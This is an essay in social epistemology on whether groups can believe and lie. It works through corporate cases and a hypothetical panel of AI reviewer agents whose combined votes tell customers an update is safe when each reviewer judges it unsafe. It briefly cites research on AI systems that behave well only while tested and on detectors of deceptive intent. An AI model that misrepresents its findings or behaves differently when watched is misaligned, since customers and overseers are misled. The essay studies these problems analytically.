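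De Ridder accepts that the company lied and changes Gilbert's account to fit. He requires each operative member to believe that the procedure they used is reliable, meaning likely to give a true result on this occasion. He rejects requiring them to believe the claim itself, which would also handle the Philip Morris case, because it would rule out the divergence cases that the account was meant to explain. Members can be wrong about whether their procedure is reliable, so a group can still form beliefs through prejudice or wishful thinking. The Philip Morris directors don't meet the condition, because they knowingly chose the company's position for its effect on sales. Whether the hiring committee believes that Caleb is the best candidate depends on whether its members see their discussion as a good way to find the best candidate or only as a way to avoid a quarrel.

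A referee suggested a harder case, in which the directors decide to defer to a respected academic who doubts that smoking causes heart disease. They think he is generally reliable, so de Ridder's condition seems to make the company's doubts genuine. De Ridder replies that it depends on whether they think deferring to him is reliable on this question. If they think their own evidence is better, they don't consider it reliable, and the company doesn't share his doubts. If they really think he knows better, the company does share them, and most of the directors will probably come to share them too.

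Members who trust a procedure have a reason to believe its result. They can reject it only in unusual circumstances, for instance if they think the procedure went wrong this once through bad luck. De Ridder therefore accepts that, under the amendment, genuine divergence cases are rarer than Gilbert's followers have supposed.

The amendment also doesn't explain how Philip Morris lies in Lackey's example. It implies that the company doesn't believe its denial, but to lie, the company must believe that the denial is false. On de Ridder's account, that would require the directors to jointly commit to the view that smoking is harmful, and in the example they never do.

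### Is lying a fair test?

Liam Kofi Bright, who spoke alongside Lackey at the 2020 conference, doubts that a theory of group belief needs to pass this test. He imagines that a magic pill makes the directors sincerely believe the company's denial, or that Anansi, a trickster from West African folklore, changes their minds without their knowledge. Bright thinks this would make no moral difference, because the company would still form its views in a way that was bound to give bad results. So he prefers a concept of group belief that helps regulators tell good procedures from bad ones to one that separates sincere statements from lies.

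Kian Mintz-Woo objected in the University of Kent discussion that people's beliefs often matter when we judge them, even if the harm is the same. Criminal law, for example, considers a defendant's state of mind. Susanne Burri added that lying causes its own harm. A lying company will claim that it followed proper procedures, and may persuade the public that experts reasonably disagree when they do not.

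Bright's concept may well serve regulators better. But Lackey's test is fair for anyone who wants to know whether a group lied, because they need a theory that can distinguish lies from sincere statements.

### Adding up the reasons

On the premise-based account, which Lackey attributes to Pettit, it makes no difference what the directors agree to say. A group believes a claim if and only if there is a set of premises that meets three conditions:

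- It is common knowledge among the operative members that the claim is true exactly when all the premises are true.
- Each operative member believes the claim exactly when he or she believes all the premises.
- For each premise, a majority of the operative members believe it.

Philip Morris denies that smoking is highly addictive or harmful. No director believes either part of this denial, so the company doesn't believe it.

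Pettigrew supports the account with an example from a pencil-sharpener factory, where 100 testers watch the same 100 safety tests on a batch. Each tester is satisfied with 99 of the results and unsure about one, which is different for each tester. So nobody believes that the batch is safe, but 99 of the 100 testers accept each result. Pettigrew thinks the group believes the batch is safe. This is plausible because, for each result that a tester is unsure about, the other 99 testers saw the same test and were satisfied.

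But as the 2021 blog post objects, the account considers only whether members believe each premise, not how confident they are. Small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If the testers as a group were 99 per cent sure that the batch had passed each of 100 tests, and the results were independent, they should be only about 37 per cent sure that it had passed them all.

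The account also can't explain beliefs that people hold for different reasons, such as the Russians' belief about Rasputin. Lackey's own objection concerns a tobacco board whose members each worry about a different disease. The next section examines that example.

### Lackey's and Hormio's alternatives

Lackey's Group Agent Account returns to the members' own beliefs about the claim. A group believes a claim if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the bases of their beliefs, added together, are not "substantively incoherent". The first condition prevents a group from choosing its beliefs at a meeting. The second is meant to ensure that the group can reason from its belief and that others can judge whether the belief is rational. On this account, Philip Morris believes that smoking is harmful because its directors all believe it on the same evidence,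 so the company's denial is a lie, as Lackey wants to show.

Pettigrew attacks the second condition with an example of two rival scientific theories. Half of the scientists in a field prefer the first theory because they value simplicity most and think it is simpler than its rival but explains less. The other half prefer the same theory because they value explanation most and think it explains more but is less simple. They all believe the theory, but their reasons contradict each other, so on Lackey's account the scientific community doesn't believe it. Yet the community teaches the theory, funds research that assumes it and hires people who can work on it. Lackey asks what would happen to the community's belief if new evidence showed that the theory was even simpler but explained even less, since this would strengthen the case for half of the scientists and weaken it for the others. Pettigrew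 replies that we could check how often the community had been right when divided in this way.

The 2021 blog post uses a similar example to argue that Lackey's account fails her own test. All 11 directors of a tobacco company believe that smoking causes cancer. Six correctly remember that tobacco contains chemical A, which causes cancer, and doesn't contain chemical B, which is harmless. The other five have A and B the wrong way round. If the company denies that smoking causes cancer, it is surely lying, but the directors' reasons are incoherent, so on Lackey's account the company has no belief to lie about. Lackey could answer that six out of 11 is a significant percentage, and that those six agree. But if she can leave out any members whose reasons don't fit, the second condition will rarely make a difference.

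Hormio's account also starts from individual beliefs but counts only those that people hold as members. On this account, a group believes a claim if and only if two conditions hold. First, a significant proportion of the operative members on that matter believe the claim as members, or believe something close enough to accept it. Second, the belief falls within the group's ethos (its goals, commitments, norms and customs). The stationery manufacturer has no belief about screenwriters because the subject falls outside its ethos. But it could believe that cute designs are better than political ones, even if nobody had ever raised the question in a meeting.

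Unlike Gilbert, Hormio separates a group's belief from its position, the view it officially adopts. If rules from higher up force a committee to hire a candidate no member thinks is the best, hiring him is the committee's decision, but the committee doesn't believe he is the best. Likewise, the denial would be Philip Morris's position but not its belief.

It is less clear what it means to believe something as a member. Hormio says that members look at a question from the group's point of view, as an employee at a store's information desk does when giving answers that reflect the store's policies. A tobacco company's director might then conclude that smoking is safe, if the company's point of view includes its interest in selling cigarettes. Hormio clearly doesn't intend this, but the account needs some way to exclude it. The same difficulty arises when an AI agent gives one answer in its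 assigned role and another under neutral questioning.

### Members who hide what they think

On Lackey's account, a group's belief depends on what its members privately think, even if they never tell each other. *The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* (2025) argues that this gives the wrong result in cases of pluralistic ignorance, where every member privately believes one thing, thinks all the others believe the opposite, and speaks and acts as if they shared that opposite view. Social scientists have studied this in students' attitudes to drinking, among other things.

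In the paper's modified version of the Philip Morris example, the directors tell each other that the evidence proves smoking is dangerous, and decide to deny this in public. But each of them secretly distrusts the science and thinks smoking is safe, because people have smoked for so long. Nobody admits this for fear of being sacked. On Lackey's account, the company believes that smoking is safe, so its public denial is honest. Yet the directors planned the denial as a lie, explained it to senior managers as one, and took care that nobody leaked the conversation. None of this makes sense unless the company believes that smoking is dangerous. Lackey herself says that a group's beliefs must be able to play a part in its deliberations, and the directors' secret opinions played no part in the company's.

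Lackey could reply that the company is wrong about its own beliefs, as people sometimes are. The paper answers that groups seem able to examine their own reasons, which would be hard to explain if they could so easily mistake what they believed. It also gives the example of a jury whose members all privately think the defendant is guilty, out of racial prejudice they are ashamed to admit. They weigh the evidence scrupulously and acquit him. On Lackey's account, the jury believes he is guilty, even though the evidence supported its verdict.

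Lackey's account is hard to repair. If we count what members openly say they believe, BP's managers can give the company a belief by saying things they don't care about. If we count only what members say both openly and sincerely, a group of mathematicians doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 4 until enough of them have said so. The paper concludes that these cases support non-summative accounts.

The objection is weaker for groups of sincere agents, because pluralistic ignorance requires members to speak as if they believed something they reject, and sincere agents don't do that. Lackey's account could therefore be right about sincere panels even if it fails for secretive boards.

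### One kind of group belief or several?

The accounts give the following answers about the original Philip Morris example.

| Account | Does the company believe its denial? | Does it believe that smoking is harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Summative | No | Yes |
| Joint acceptance | Yes | No |
| De Ridder's amendment | No | Only if the directors also jointly committed to this view |
| Premise-based | No | Yes |
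| Group Agent Account | No | Yes |
| Hormio's account | No | Yes, if the directors believe it as members |

Each "yes" in the last column is there because the directors themselves believe that smoking is harmful. But they are not sincere, since they agreed to present as true something each of them rejects. So the example can't show whether a group can lie when all its members are sincere.

Broncano-Berrocal warns against choosing a theory only by how well it fits our intuitions about examples. The warning applies to Lackey's argument, which depends on the intuition that Philip Morris lied, and to the other side's examples of committees and pencil sharpeners.

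The 2021 blog post suggests that we don't have to choose one notion of group belief, because different notions suit different purposes. A summative account works well for reporting public opinion, but explaining a university's behaviour may require a different notion. If the university pays women less and promotes them less often, it acts as if it believed their work was worth less, even if hardly anyone there believes this.

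Courts may need more than one notion of group belief. According to the post, a fine makes sense if most of a company's directors knew its statement was false, because shareholders who lose money will put pressure on the board. If the company's own procedures for forming beliefs led to the view it denied in public, ordering it to change its internal rules makes more sense.

By 2022, Pettigrew had gone further and concluded that we should stop talking about what groups believe, because such talk has so many possible meanings that listeners will often pick the wrong one. Suppose the hiring committee's official rules forbid discussion and give the job to the candidate whose ranks add up to the lowest total. That is Agnes, with two first places and a fourth, for a total of 6. The members talk anyway and agree on Caleb. The committee then believes in one sense that Agnes is the best candidate,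 and in another that Caleb is. Someone who hears only that "the committee believes Caleb is best" can't tell whether this is the result of the official procedure, an informal compromise or the opinion of most members.

Anyone who says that an AI system "believed" its answer was false should therefore explain what "believed" means. The operator of the software panel would need to know whether the reviewers thought the update was unsafe or only the system's records indicated that it was. If the reviewers knew it was unsafe and the customer still received the answer "safe", better reviewers might not help, because the fault could lie in the program that combines their votes.

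## Can a group disbelieve what its sincere members lead it to say?

The Philip Morris directors all agreed to publish something they rejected, so their case can't show whether a group can lie when its members are sincere. Lackey describes a case in which everyone reports honestly, and Pettigrew retells it in the 2021 blog post.

### Three directors and three diseases

A tobacco company has three directors. They all know that smoking is safe if and only if it causes none of three diseases, and each believes it causes exactly one.

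| | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Does it cause emphysema? | Does it cause heart disease? | Is smoking safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | No |

Suppose the company announces that smoking is safe, because this follows from the majority votes on lung cancer, emphysema and heart disease. Lackey says that the company has lied, but on the premise-based account it hasn't, because it believes what it says. For each disease, two of the three directors believe that smoking doesn't cause it, so the company believes that smoking is safe.

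Lackey objects that the premise-based account gives companies a way to acquire convenient beliefs, as Graf (2021) explains in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review named after Lackey's book. Each director can think smoking is dangerous, for one reason or another, while the company "happily proclaims otherwise". Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, similarly describes a board that plans how its members will vote so that the company will count as believing its own denial.

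Pettigrew doesn't think the account makes this so easy, because its conditions are about what the directors believe. A director who votes "no" on lung cancer while believing "yes" changes the minutes but not the company's belief. To change the belief, the company would have to change the directors' minds, which it could also do on Lackey's account.

The company has more control over the list of premises. The board votes "no" three times if the chair asks about the diseases one at a time, but votes "yes" unanimously if the chair asks whether smoking causes any of them. Both ways of asking meet the account's conditions as Pettigrew states them, so the company would believe both that smoking is safe and that it is unsafe. Defenders of the account have to say which list counts, presumably the one the group actually uses to settle the matter. But then a developer who writes the checklist for a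 panel of AI agents has a large influence on what the panel believes, however honestly the agents answer.

### Do the directors' reasons fit together?

The announcement is a lie only if the company believes that smoking is unsafe, which is more than lacking the belief that it is safe. All the directors think it is unsafe, which satisfies the first condition of Lackey's Group Agent Account. The second condition is that the bases of their beliefs fit together, and whether they do depends on what counts as a basis. The analysis that follows is ours, not Lackey's.

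Suppose a director's basis for a conclusion includes only what supports it. Director 1 thinks smoking is unsafe because it causes emphysema, Director 2 because it causes lung cancer, and Director 3 because it causes heart disease. These reasons are compatible, since smoking causes all three diseases. The company then believes that smoking is unsafe, and its announcement is a lie if it meets the other conditions for lying.

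Now suppose that the basis includes everything each director believes about the three diseases. Director 1 believes that smoking causes emphysema, and the other two believe that it doesn't. The directors are similarly split over the other two diseases. Together, these beliefs are about as incoherent as they could be, so the company doesn't believe that smoking is unsafe. It doesn't believe that smoking is safe either, because none of the directors does. Since the company has no view on whether smoking is safe, it can't lie about it.

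Counting only supporting reasons seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "basis". Director 1's belief that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer doesn't support his conclusion that smoking is unsafe. If he came to believe that it also causes lung cancer, he would still think it unsafe, and with more reason.

This way of counting would also help Lackey with Pettigrew's example of the 11 directors who disagree about the chemistry of tobacco. Tobacco could contain both of the chemicals they have in mind, so their reasons conflict only if we include each side's belief that the other side's chemical is absent and harmless. Without those beliefs, the company's denial qualifies as a lie, as it should. The condition would still exclude some groups, such as the scientists in Pettigrew's other example. Neither half of them could reach its conclusion without its own view of whether simplicity or explanation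 matters more, so their reasons conflict however we count them.

However, Lackey wants a group to be able to reason from its beliefs, and the tobacco board would find this hard. If a regulator told the company to print a warning on its packets, the directors would agree that a warning was needed and then vote down "causes lung cancer", "causes emphysema" and "causes heart disease" in turn. The software reviewers would have the same trouble if someone asked them which defect to fix. Someone who favors the more inclusive way of counting can say that such a group hasn't really made up its mind.

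An AI reviewer might also return "unsafe" without giving a reason. Ball asks whether some group beliefs have no basis. If so, there would be nothing to which Lackey's condition could apply.

Hormio's account avoids the question about bases because it depends only on whether members believe a claim, or something close enough that they can accept it. Hormio explains that accepting the claim must not directly conflict with what the members believe in their roles. "Smoking is safe" directly conflicts with what every director believes. If they hold these beliefs as directors, and the safety of cigarettes is part of the company's business, then the company believes that smoking is unsafe.

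Pettigrew mentions another possible test: whether the members' beliefs would survive a discussion. If each director persuaded the other two about the disease he or she was worried about, they would all come to believe that smoking causes all three, but if each gave way to the majority, they would all come to believe that smoking is safe. Which outcome is more reasonable depends on how sure they are and what evidence they have.

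### How sure are the members?

Pettigrew finds the example tricky, and suspects that our reaction to it is influenced by knowing the harm that tobacco companies did. He therefore replaces the board with the scientific committee of a public health organisation and gives its members degrees of confidence. Because so much is at stake, they count as believing that a risk is absent only if they are more than 95 per cent sure that it is absent. By bad luck, their evidence is very misleading.

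| | Sure it doesn't cause lung cancer | Sure it doesn't cause emphysema | Sure it doesn't cause heart disease | Sure it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 99% | 93% | 99% | At most 93% |
| Member 2 | 93% | 99% | 99% | At most 93% |
| Member 3 | 99% | 99% | 93% | At most 93% |
| Average | 97% | 97% | 97% | |

No committee member believes that smoking is safe, because nobody can be more confident that all three risks are absent than that any one of them is. But the committee's average confidence that each risk is absent is 97 per cent, above the 95 per cent threshold. The committee could then be more than 95 per cent sure that all three are absent, and if so, Pettigrew thinks it could sincerely say that smoking is safe.

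If the committee treats the three risks as independent, its confidence that smoking is safe drops to 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91 per cent. That is too low to count as belief, yet on the premise-based account the committee still believes that smoking is safe, because a majority believes each premise. Pettigrew concludes that Lackey is right to reject the account but wrong about where it fails.

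Averaging the members' confidence in each risk is only one way to combine their views, and a rough calculation shows how much the method matters.

| How the committee combines its members' views | Its confidence that smoking is safe |
|---|---|
| Average the members' confidence that smoking is safe | 91–93% |
| Average each risk separately, and treat the risks as independent | 91% |
| Average each risk separately, and assume that smoking causes all three diseases or none | 97% |
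| Treat each member as having separate evidence | Over 99.99% |

Only the last two methods raise the committee's confidence above 95 per cent, and both make it more confident than any of its members. This looks suspicious for the third method, because no member treats the diseases as a single unit. Member 1, for example, considers emphysema seven times as likely as lung cancer.

Multiplying the members' odds can be reasonable if they have separate evidence. Suppose each member started out undecided about every risk and then saw studies that the others hadn't. Two members now put the odds against emphysema at 99 to 1, and the third puts them at about 13 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives about 130,000 to 1. If they had all read the same studies, multiplying would count those studies three times, and some kind of average would be more sensible.

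Pettigrew grants that averaging has faults and that thresholds for belief lead to a well-known puzzle about lotteries. You can be more than 95 per cent sure that each of 100 tickets will lose, yet know that one of them will win.

However, this example doesn't test whether a group can lie, because the committee thinks smoking is very probably safe whichever method it uses. A flat statement that smoking is safe is therefore at worst an exaggeration. Even the looser definition of lying requires a group to be more confident that its statement is false than that it is true.

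Figures closer to Lackey's board give a different result. Suppose each of three directors is 95 per cent sure that smoking causes a different disease, and 95 per cent sure that it doesn't cause the other two. Their average confidence that smoking doesn't cause a given disease is 65 per cent. If the company adopts that average and the risks are independent, it should be only 27 per cent sure that smoking is safe, so it would be announcing something it considers probably false. But if the directors started out undecided and have separate evidence, the company should multiply their odds instead. Two directors put the odds against each disease at 19 to 1 and the third puts them at 1 to 19, which gives combined odds of 19 to 1 against. The company should then be about 86 per cent sure that smoking is safe, although no director would be more than 5 per cent sure.

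So there is some reason to accept the premise-based verdict when the members know different things. Three copies of the same language model that read the same code have mostly the same evidence and are likely to misread it in similar ways, so they are closer to the 27 per cent case. But these figures concern what a group should believe, which isn't always what it does believe.

### One rule for believing and another for speaking

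Lackey and the defenders of the premise-based account agree about how the tobacco company arrives at its announcement but disagree about how it arrives at its belief. A group's belief rule is whatever determines what the group believes, given its members' judgements and its records. Its assertion rule is whatever determines what the group says to outsiders, given the same inputs.

A group's statement is insincere if the group believes it is false. If the two rules always give the same result and the group's beliefs are consistent, the group can't make an insincere statement, because it believes whatever it says. So an insincere statement requires the rules to differ, but it is enough that they give opposite answers for the votes the members actually cast.

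The directors' votes give the following results, depending on whether each rule uses their votes on the premises or on the conclusion.

| The belief rule uses votes on | The assertion rule uses votes on | The group believes smoking is | The group says smoking is | Is the statement insincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Premises | Safe | Safe | No |
| Conclusion | Premises | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |
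| Premises | Conclusion | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Conclusion | Conclusion | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |

The operator of an AI system can choose its assertion rule by writing it in code. Whether anyone can choose the belief rule depends on which theory of group belief is right. On the joint acceptance account, members can choose it by agreeing to be bound by a procedure. On Lackey's account they can't, because the group's belief depends on what its members think, regardless of what they agree to.

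According to Hyska, Lackey expects group assertion and group belief to follow different rules because we can authorise someone else to speak for us, but nobody can believe something on our behalf. A spokesperson can therefore make a group's assertions, while the group's beliefs depend on its operative members.

Hyska gives an example in which this goes wrong although nobody is insincere. At a press conference, someone asks a pharmaceutical company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is safe if a patient crushes the pill's coating. She is authorised to answer but doesn't know the company's view and has no time to ask, so she makes her best guess and says it is. Most of the board believe the opposite, because confidential tests have shown that crushing the coating releases the drug at once and raises the risk of overdose. On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something it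 believes to be false without realising it, because the board hasn't yet heard about the statement.

The board might not realise it even afterwards. If each member wrongly thought that the others considered the drug safe (a case of pluralistic ignorance), they would all take the statement to be what the company believes. Hyska therefore thinks that, on Lackey's account, groups are especially likely to be wrong about their own beliefs. Software reviewers that never see each other's votes could easily make the same mistake, each assuming that it alone objects.

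The spokesperson lacked information, and a phone call to the board would have prevented the false statement. The program that combines the software reviewers' votes already has every vote it requested. More votes wouldn't help, because the fault is in how the program combines them. In both cases it is hard to find anyone who intended to deceive, which is a problem for definitions of lying that require that intention.

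Lackey's belief rule may also count people who seem perfectly honest as liars. Boyd imagines that everyone in the Toronto Maple Leafs, an ice hockey team, thinks the same political candidate is the best. They have never discussed it, and the organisation considers itself apolitical. When someone asks its president which party the team supports, he replies that it has no stance. On Lackey's account, the team does have a belief about who should hold office, so the president's answer may be false, and perhaps even a lie. Boyd finds this odd. Hormio can avoid this result because politics falls outside the team's ethos.

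### The mirror case

In the third row of the table above, a group believes what follows from its votes on the premises but says what its members think about the conclusion, which is the reverse of the tobacco case. Graf and Hyska present Lackey's objection only for statements that the members reject, so the following example is our own.

A health charity has a scientific committee whose three members hold the same opinions as the tobacco directors. Under the charity's rules, the committee votes on whether smoking causes each of three diseases, and whatever follows from the votes becomes the charity's view. The committee votes no on all three, so the charity closes its stop-smoking clinics and spends the money on something else. A journalist then asks whether smoking is safe. The press officer, who knows nothing about the votes, asks each committee member in private. All three honestly answer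 that it is unsafe, and the press officer tells the journalist so.

On the premise-based account, the charity believes that smoking is safe, so it has told the journalist something it believes to be false. The committee members and the press officer all believe the statement. The statement is also true, but the charity could still have lied, since a lie can happen to be true.

It seems absurd to accuse the charity of insincerity when everyone involved told the truth as they saw it, and someone who already doubts the premise-based account will take this as another reason to reject it. But a reader who relied on the statement would wrongly expect the charity to help people give up smoking, when its clinics are still closed. Pettigrew points out that we often ascribe beliefs to groups to explain what they do, and the charity acts as if smoking were safe. The more the charity's behaviour depends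 on the committee's votes, the more reasonable it is to say that its statement misrepresents its view.

On the joint acceptance account, the charity also lies if the committee members openly agreed to let the votes stand as its view. Schwengerer still allows for this kind of group lie. The members' private answers to the press officer don't change this, because giving them didn't commit the members to anything together. If they had met and openly agreed that smoking was unsafe, the charity would have changed its mind, and the statement would have been sincere.

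The same thing could happen with the three software reviewers. One program might use the votes on data leaks, old files and attackers to decide whether to install the update automatically. Another might answer customers' questions by asking each reviewer whether the update is safe. Customers would then read that the update was unsafe while their computers were installing it.

### An answer from the records

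A belief rule may use a group's records as well as its members' opinions. Suppose again that the operator replaces a panel's reviewers with a newer model but keeps the log of past verdicts. An old entry lists an update as safe, but the new reviewers all find the same security hole in it. When a customer asks about the update, the program checks the log and answers "safe".

Ball gives a reason to think that a record can be a group's belief. In Ball's example, an organisation has a written policy for a situation that rarely comes up. The person who wrote it has left, and none of the current staff has an opinion on the matter. If the situation arises, they will look up the policy and follow it. Ball suggests that the organisation already believes what is written in the policy, and that looking it up is like a person recalling something.

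This supports the log only up to a point, because Ball's staff have no opinion, while the new reviewers disagree with the old verdict. A person who rejects an old diary entry no longer believes what it says. But that person also usually stops acting on it, whereas the installation program will keep installing the update if it still relies on the log. It is also unclear whether the panel is still the same group. A company can survive the replacement of its whole board, but three agents with no other shared history may not form a group that survives such a change.

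Pettit expects groups to stand by their earlier verdicts so that they stay consistent. If a group's log is part of its belief rule for this reason, the panel believes the update is safe and the program's answer is sincere. A fresh poll of the reviewers would then produce an insincere answer, as in the mirror case. On accounts where only the present members count, the program's answer is insincere and the poll's is sincere.

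Hormio would object to both answers. On Hormio's account, an honest group statement must not conflict with the group's existing knowledge or with the beliefs of its relevant members, unless the group can give a coherent rationale. "Safe" conflicts with what the new reviewers believe, and "unsafe" conflicts with the log, if the old verdict counts as knowledge. The operator could fix the second conflict by recording why the old verdict was wrong, which seems sensible on any of these accounts.

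### What the accounts say about each case

The table below collects the verdicts. "No view" means the group believes neither its statement nor the opposite. For the joint acceptance account, we assume the members openly agreed to be bound by their votes on the premises and by the log.

| Account | Tobacco board says "safe" | Pettigrew's committee says "safe" | Charity in the mirror case says "unsafe" | Panel says "safe" from its log |
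|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | Insincere | No view | Sincere | Insincere |
| Joint acceptance | Sincere | Sincere | Insincere | Sincere |
| De Ridder's amendment | Usually no view | Sincere if the members trust the procedure | Usually no view | Usually no view |
| Premise-based | Sincere | Sincere | Insincere | Sincere if the log counts as a premise |
| Group Agent Account, counting only supporting reasons | Insincere | No view | Sincere | Insincere |
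| Group Agent Account, counting all relevant beliefs | No view | No view | No view | Insincere |
| Hormio's account | Insincere | Possibly sincere | Sincere | Insincere |

De Ridder's amendment usually leaves the group with no view because it requires the members to think their procedure is reliable on this occasion. The tobacco directors would find that hard to believe, since they all think the procedure has just given the wrong answer. Pettigrew's committee members could believe it, because they all consider the result very likely to be true. On Hormio's account, that committee may also count as sincere, because being 93 per cent sure that smoking is safe doesn't conflict with accepting that it is.

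No account counts both the tobacco company and the charity as sincere. The opinions behind their statements are the same, but the statements contradict each other, so a group with consistent beliefs can't believe both. If an account gives the group any view on whether smoking is safe, one of the statements contradicts that view. So a group can disbelieve what its sincere members lead it to say, whether Lackey or the premise-based account is right. The two accounts differ here only on which statement is insincere.

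The members of the tobacco board and the charity may be too divided for either group to have a view, in which case this conclusion doesn't follow for them. That objection doesn't apply to the log, where the new reviewers all reject the answer for the same reason.

Another way to rule out a mismatch between a group's statements and its beliefs is to say that a group believes whatever its assertion rule makes it say. But then no group could ever lie, including the real tobacco companies. Lackey holds that an account of group belief must distinguish a group that asserts its belief from one that lies. Ball, who criticises much else in Lackey's book, agrees.

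The software panel from the opening example produces only a message to the customer. No installation program or log uses the reviewers' votes on data leaks, old files and attackers. If we conclude from those votes that the panel believes the update is safe, that belief explains only the message. The reviewers would think the update unsafe even if the program had never printed anything, and anyone could find this out by asking them. Lackey's verdict that the message goes against what the panel believes is therefore more plausible for a panel this simple. The premise-based account has a better case when the votes also control what the system does.

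## Is it a lie or only a mistake?

Suppose Lackey is right, and the panel of software reviewers believes the update is unsafe while the customer reads that it is safe. Many people would still hesitate to call the message a lie, because nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The reviewers answered honestly, the program counted their votes correctly, and the developer thought a checklist was a sensible way to judge an update. Similarly, if a car's fuel gauge shows a full tank while its trip computer correctly shows an empty one, the car has a fault but isn't lying.

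Some researchers who study dishonest AI make the same assumption about intent. Smith and Chughtai (2025), who worry about systems that behave well only while someone is testing them, define a deception detector as a method for detecting a system's deceptive intent. Even a perfect detector would find no such intent in any of the three reviewers, and the customer would still get the wrong message.

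The objection holds only if lying requires an intention to deceive and a group cannot have that intention unless some of its members do. Most philosophers who write about lying now deny the first claim, and the second is also disputed.

### Lying without hoping to fool anyone

Marsili's case against the intent clause starts with a robber called Pete. A security camera has filmed Pete at the scene of the crime, so he knows nobody will believe him if he says he wasn't there. But under an odd local law, the judge will set a lower bail if he denies being there. Pete plans to skip bail, so he denies it. He seems to be lying, although he doesn't hope to fool anyone.

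The group version is an invented sequel to the Volkswagen scandal. In it, the public has conclusive proof that the board ordered the device that cheated the emissions tests. The company's lawyers find a loophole that prevents any court from convicting anyone as long as the company never admits that the board knew. So Volkswagen states, in public and at the trial, that the board didn't know. It doesn't expect anyone to believe this and only needs to have it on the record. Marsili thinks Volkswagen is lying, and drops the intent clause from his definition.

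Lackey's definition can partly handle such cases, because speakers who try to conceal information also count as deceptive. Perhaps Pete is trying to conceal his part in the robbery. Marsili replies, following the philosopher Don Fallis, that nobody can conceal information from people who already have it, and the police have the film. Pete could irrationally hope to conceal it anyway, but he would be lying just as much without that hope.

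Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) defend the older view in *Don't be deceived*. They argue that even bald-faced lies, which seem too blatant to fool anyone, are deceitful because the liar means to deceive at least some of the hearers. Volkswagen, for example, might hope to fool the few customers who haven't followed the news. *Bald-faced lying to institutions* (2024) replies that this is true only of some people who lie to institutions or large audiences. Someone who tells a bald-faced lie to an institution wants to manipulate it, which doesn't require deceiving it. Volkswagen wants an acquittal, and it can get one from a judge who doesn't believe its statement.

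These examples are weaker evidence that the software panel lied than they may seem. Volkswagen doesn't intend to deceive, but it knows what it is saying and that it is false, and says it for a purpose. An employee who lies for her boss may not care whether anyone believes her, but she knows that she is lying. The software reviewers don't know what the customer reads. So someone could agree with Marsili about Volkswagen and still think a liar has to be aware of saying something false.

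### How sure does the group have to be?

Marsili's definition has no awareness condition, so his belief clause alone has to separate lies from honest statements. He compares three versions of it. The strictest requires the group to believe that its statement is false. A weaker one, which he adapts from Carson and Sorensen, requires only that the group not believe it is true. Marsili's own version requires the group to be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. The table applies them to three cases from earlier sections.

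| Case | Believes it is false | Doesn't believe it is true | More confident that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris denies that smoking is harmful, and its directors are sure that it is harmful | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| The National Security Council says Iraq has weapons it probably doesn't have | Not a lie | Lie | Lie |
| BP says its chemicals are safe and has no idea whether they are | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |

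Marsili rejects the weaker clause because of the BP case. BP made its statement because environmental groups had criticised the chemicals, and it never tried to find out whether the chemicals were toxic. That is bullshit in Lackey's sense, and a definition that counts it as lying doesn't distinguish hiding the truth from never trying to find it.

A default answer can put an AI system in BP's position. Suppose a customer asks whether the update is safe for a ten-year-old laptop. No reviewer has considered old laptops, but the program answers "yes" to every question that drew no objections. The panel is no more confident that this answer is false than that it is true, so by Marsili's test it hasn't lied. Calling the answer bullshit is also awkward. BP's managers didn't care about the facts because they had money and a reputation to protect. Nothing in the panel corresponds to that attitude,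 unless the developer chose the default to keep customers happy.

Under Marsili's test, a panel that says the update is "safe" is lying if it gives the update a 49 per cent chance of being safe, but only exaggerating if it gives it a 51 per cent chance. This is an odd place for a sharp line, since in both cases the panel should have said that it didn't know.

It is also unclear how to apply the test to a divided group, as Marsili admits. He imagines one in which 10 per cent of the members are certain that a claim is true, 20 per cent think it is probably true, 30 per cent are unsure, 25 per cent think it is probably false and 15 per cent are certain that it is false. More members lean towards "false" than towards "true", but neither side has a majority. Averaging the members' confidence doesn't settle whether the group would be lying if it asserted the claim, because the result depends on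 how much confidence "probably" stands for. If "probably true" means 75 per cent confidence and "probably false" means 25 per cent, the average is 46 per cent and the group would be lying. If they mean 90 and 40 per cent, the average is 53 per cent and it would not.

A group can also misrepresent what it intends to do. Marsili describes a university faculty whose students object to donations from a disgraced company, E-Corp. The faculty is almost certain that E-Corp will never offer money again, but has decided to accept if it does. It then pledges to the students never to accept E-Corp funding. The faculty believes it will never accept the money, yet the pledge looks like a lie. Marsili therefore extends his test from beliefs to intentions, so that a group is insincere if it is closer to intending the opposite of what it pledges. A system that promises never to install an update without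 asking would fail the extended test if it planned to install urgent updates without asking, even if it expected none.

### A false statement that the group didn't know about

Without an awareness condition, a definition of group lying can count a mistake as a lie. In Hyska's example, a pharmaceutical company's spokesperson unknowingly contradicts her board's confidential tests. The company has lied on Marsili's definition, even though the spokesperson only guessed wrong and the board didn't know that she had said anything.

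Lackey can avoid this verdict by asking whether the company intended to be deceptive. That depends on what a group intention is, which she leaves open, so Hyska tests the main accounts. On Michael Bratman's, two people share an intention only if each of them has it. On Gilbert's, the members must have openly expressed their readiness to commit themselves together. The board members met neither condition, so on either account the company had no deceptive intention and didn't lie. By the same reasoning, the health charity in the mirror case didn't lie either.

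Hyska then adds a scheming executive who has deliberately kept the spokesperson ignorant of the tests and the board ignorant of the press conference, so that nobody could say the company intended to deceive. The board's intentions are the same as before, and the company still hasn't lied on either account. But this now looks like the kind of evasion Lackey wants to prevent.

On a functionalist account of intention, the executive's company might have the intention that a lie requires. Functionalists identify an intention by what it does, so a state of the whole organisation can be an intention if it combines with the organisation's beliefs and desires to produce its actions, whatever the members have in mind. Hyska doubts that Lackey can accept this, because nobody can intend something on our behalf, just as nobody can believe something on our behalf. Lackey holds that a group's beliefs stay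 close to its members' beliefs, and by the same reasoning its intentions should stay close to theirs.

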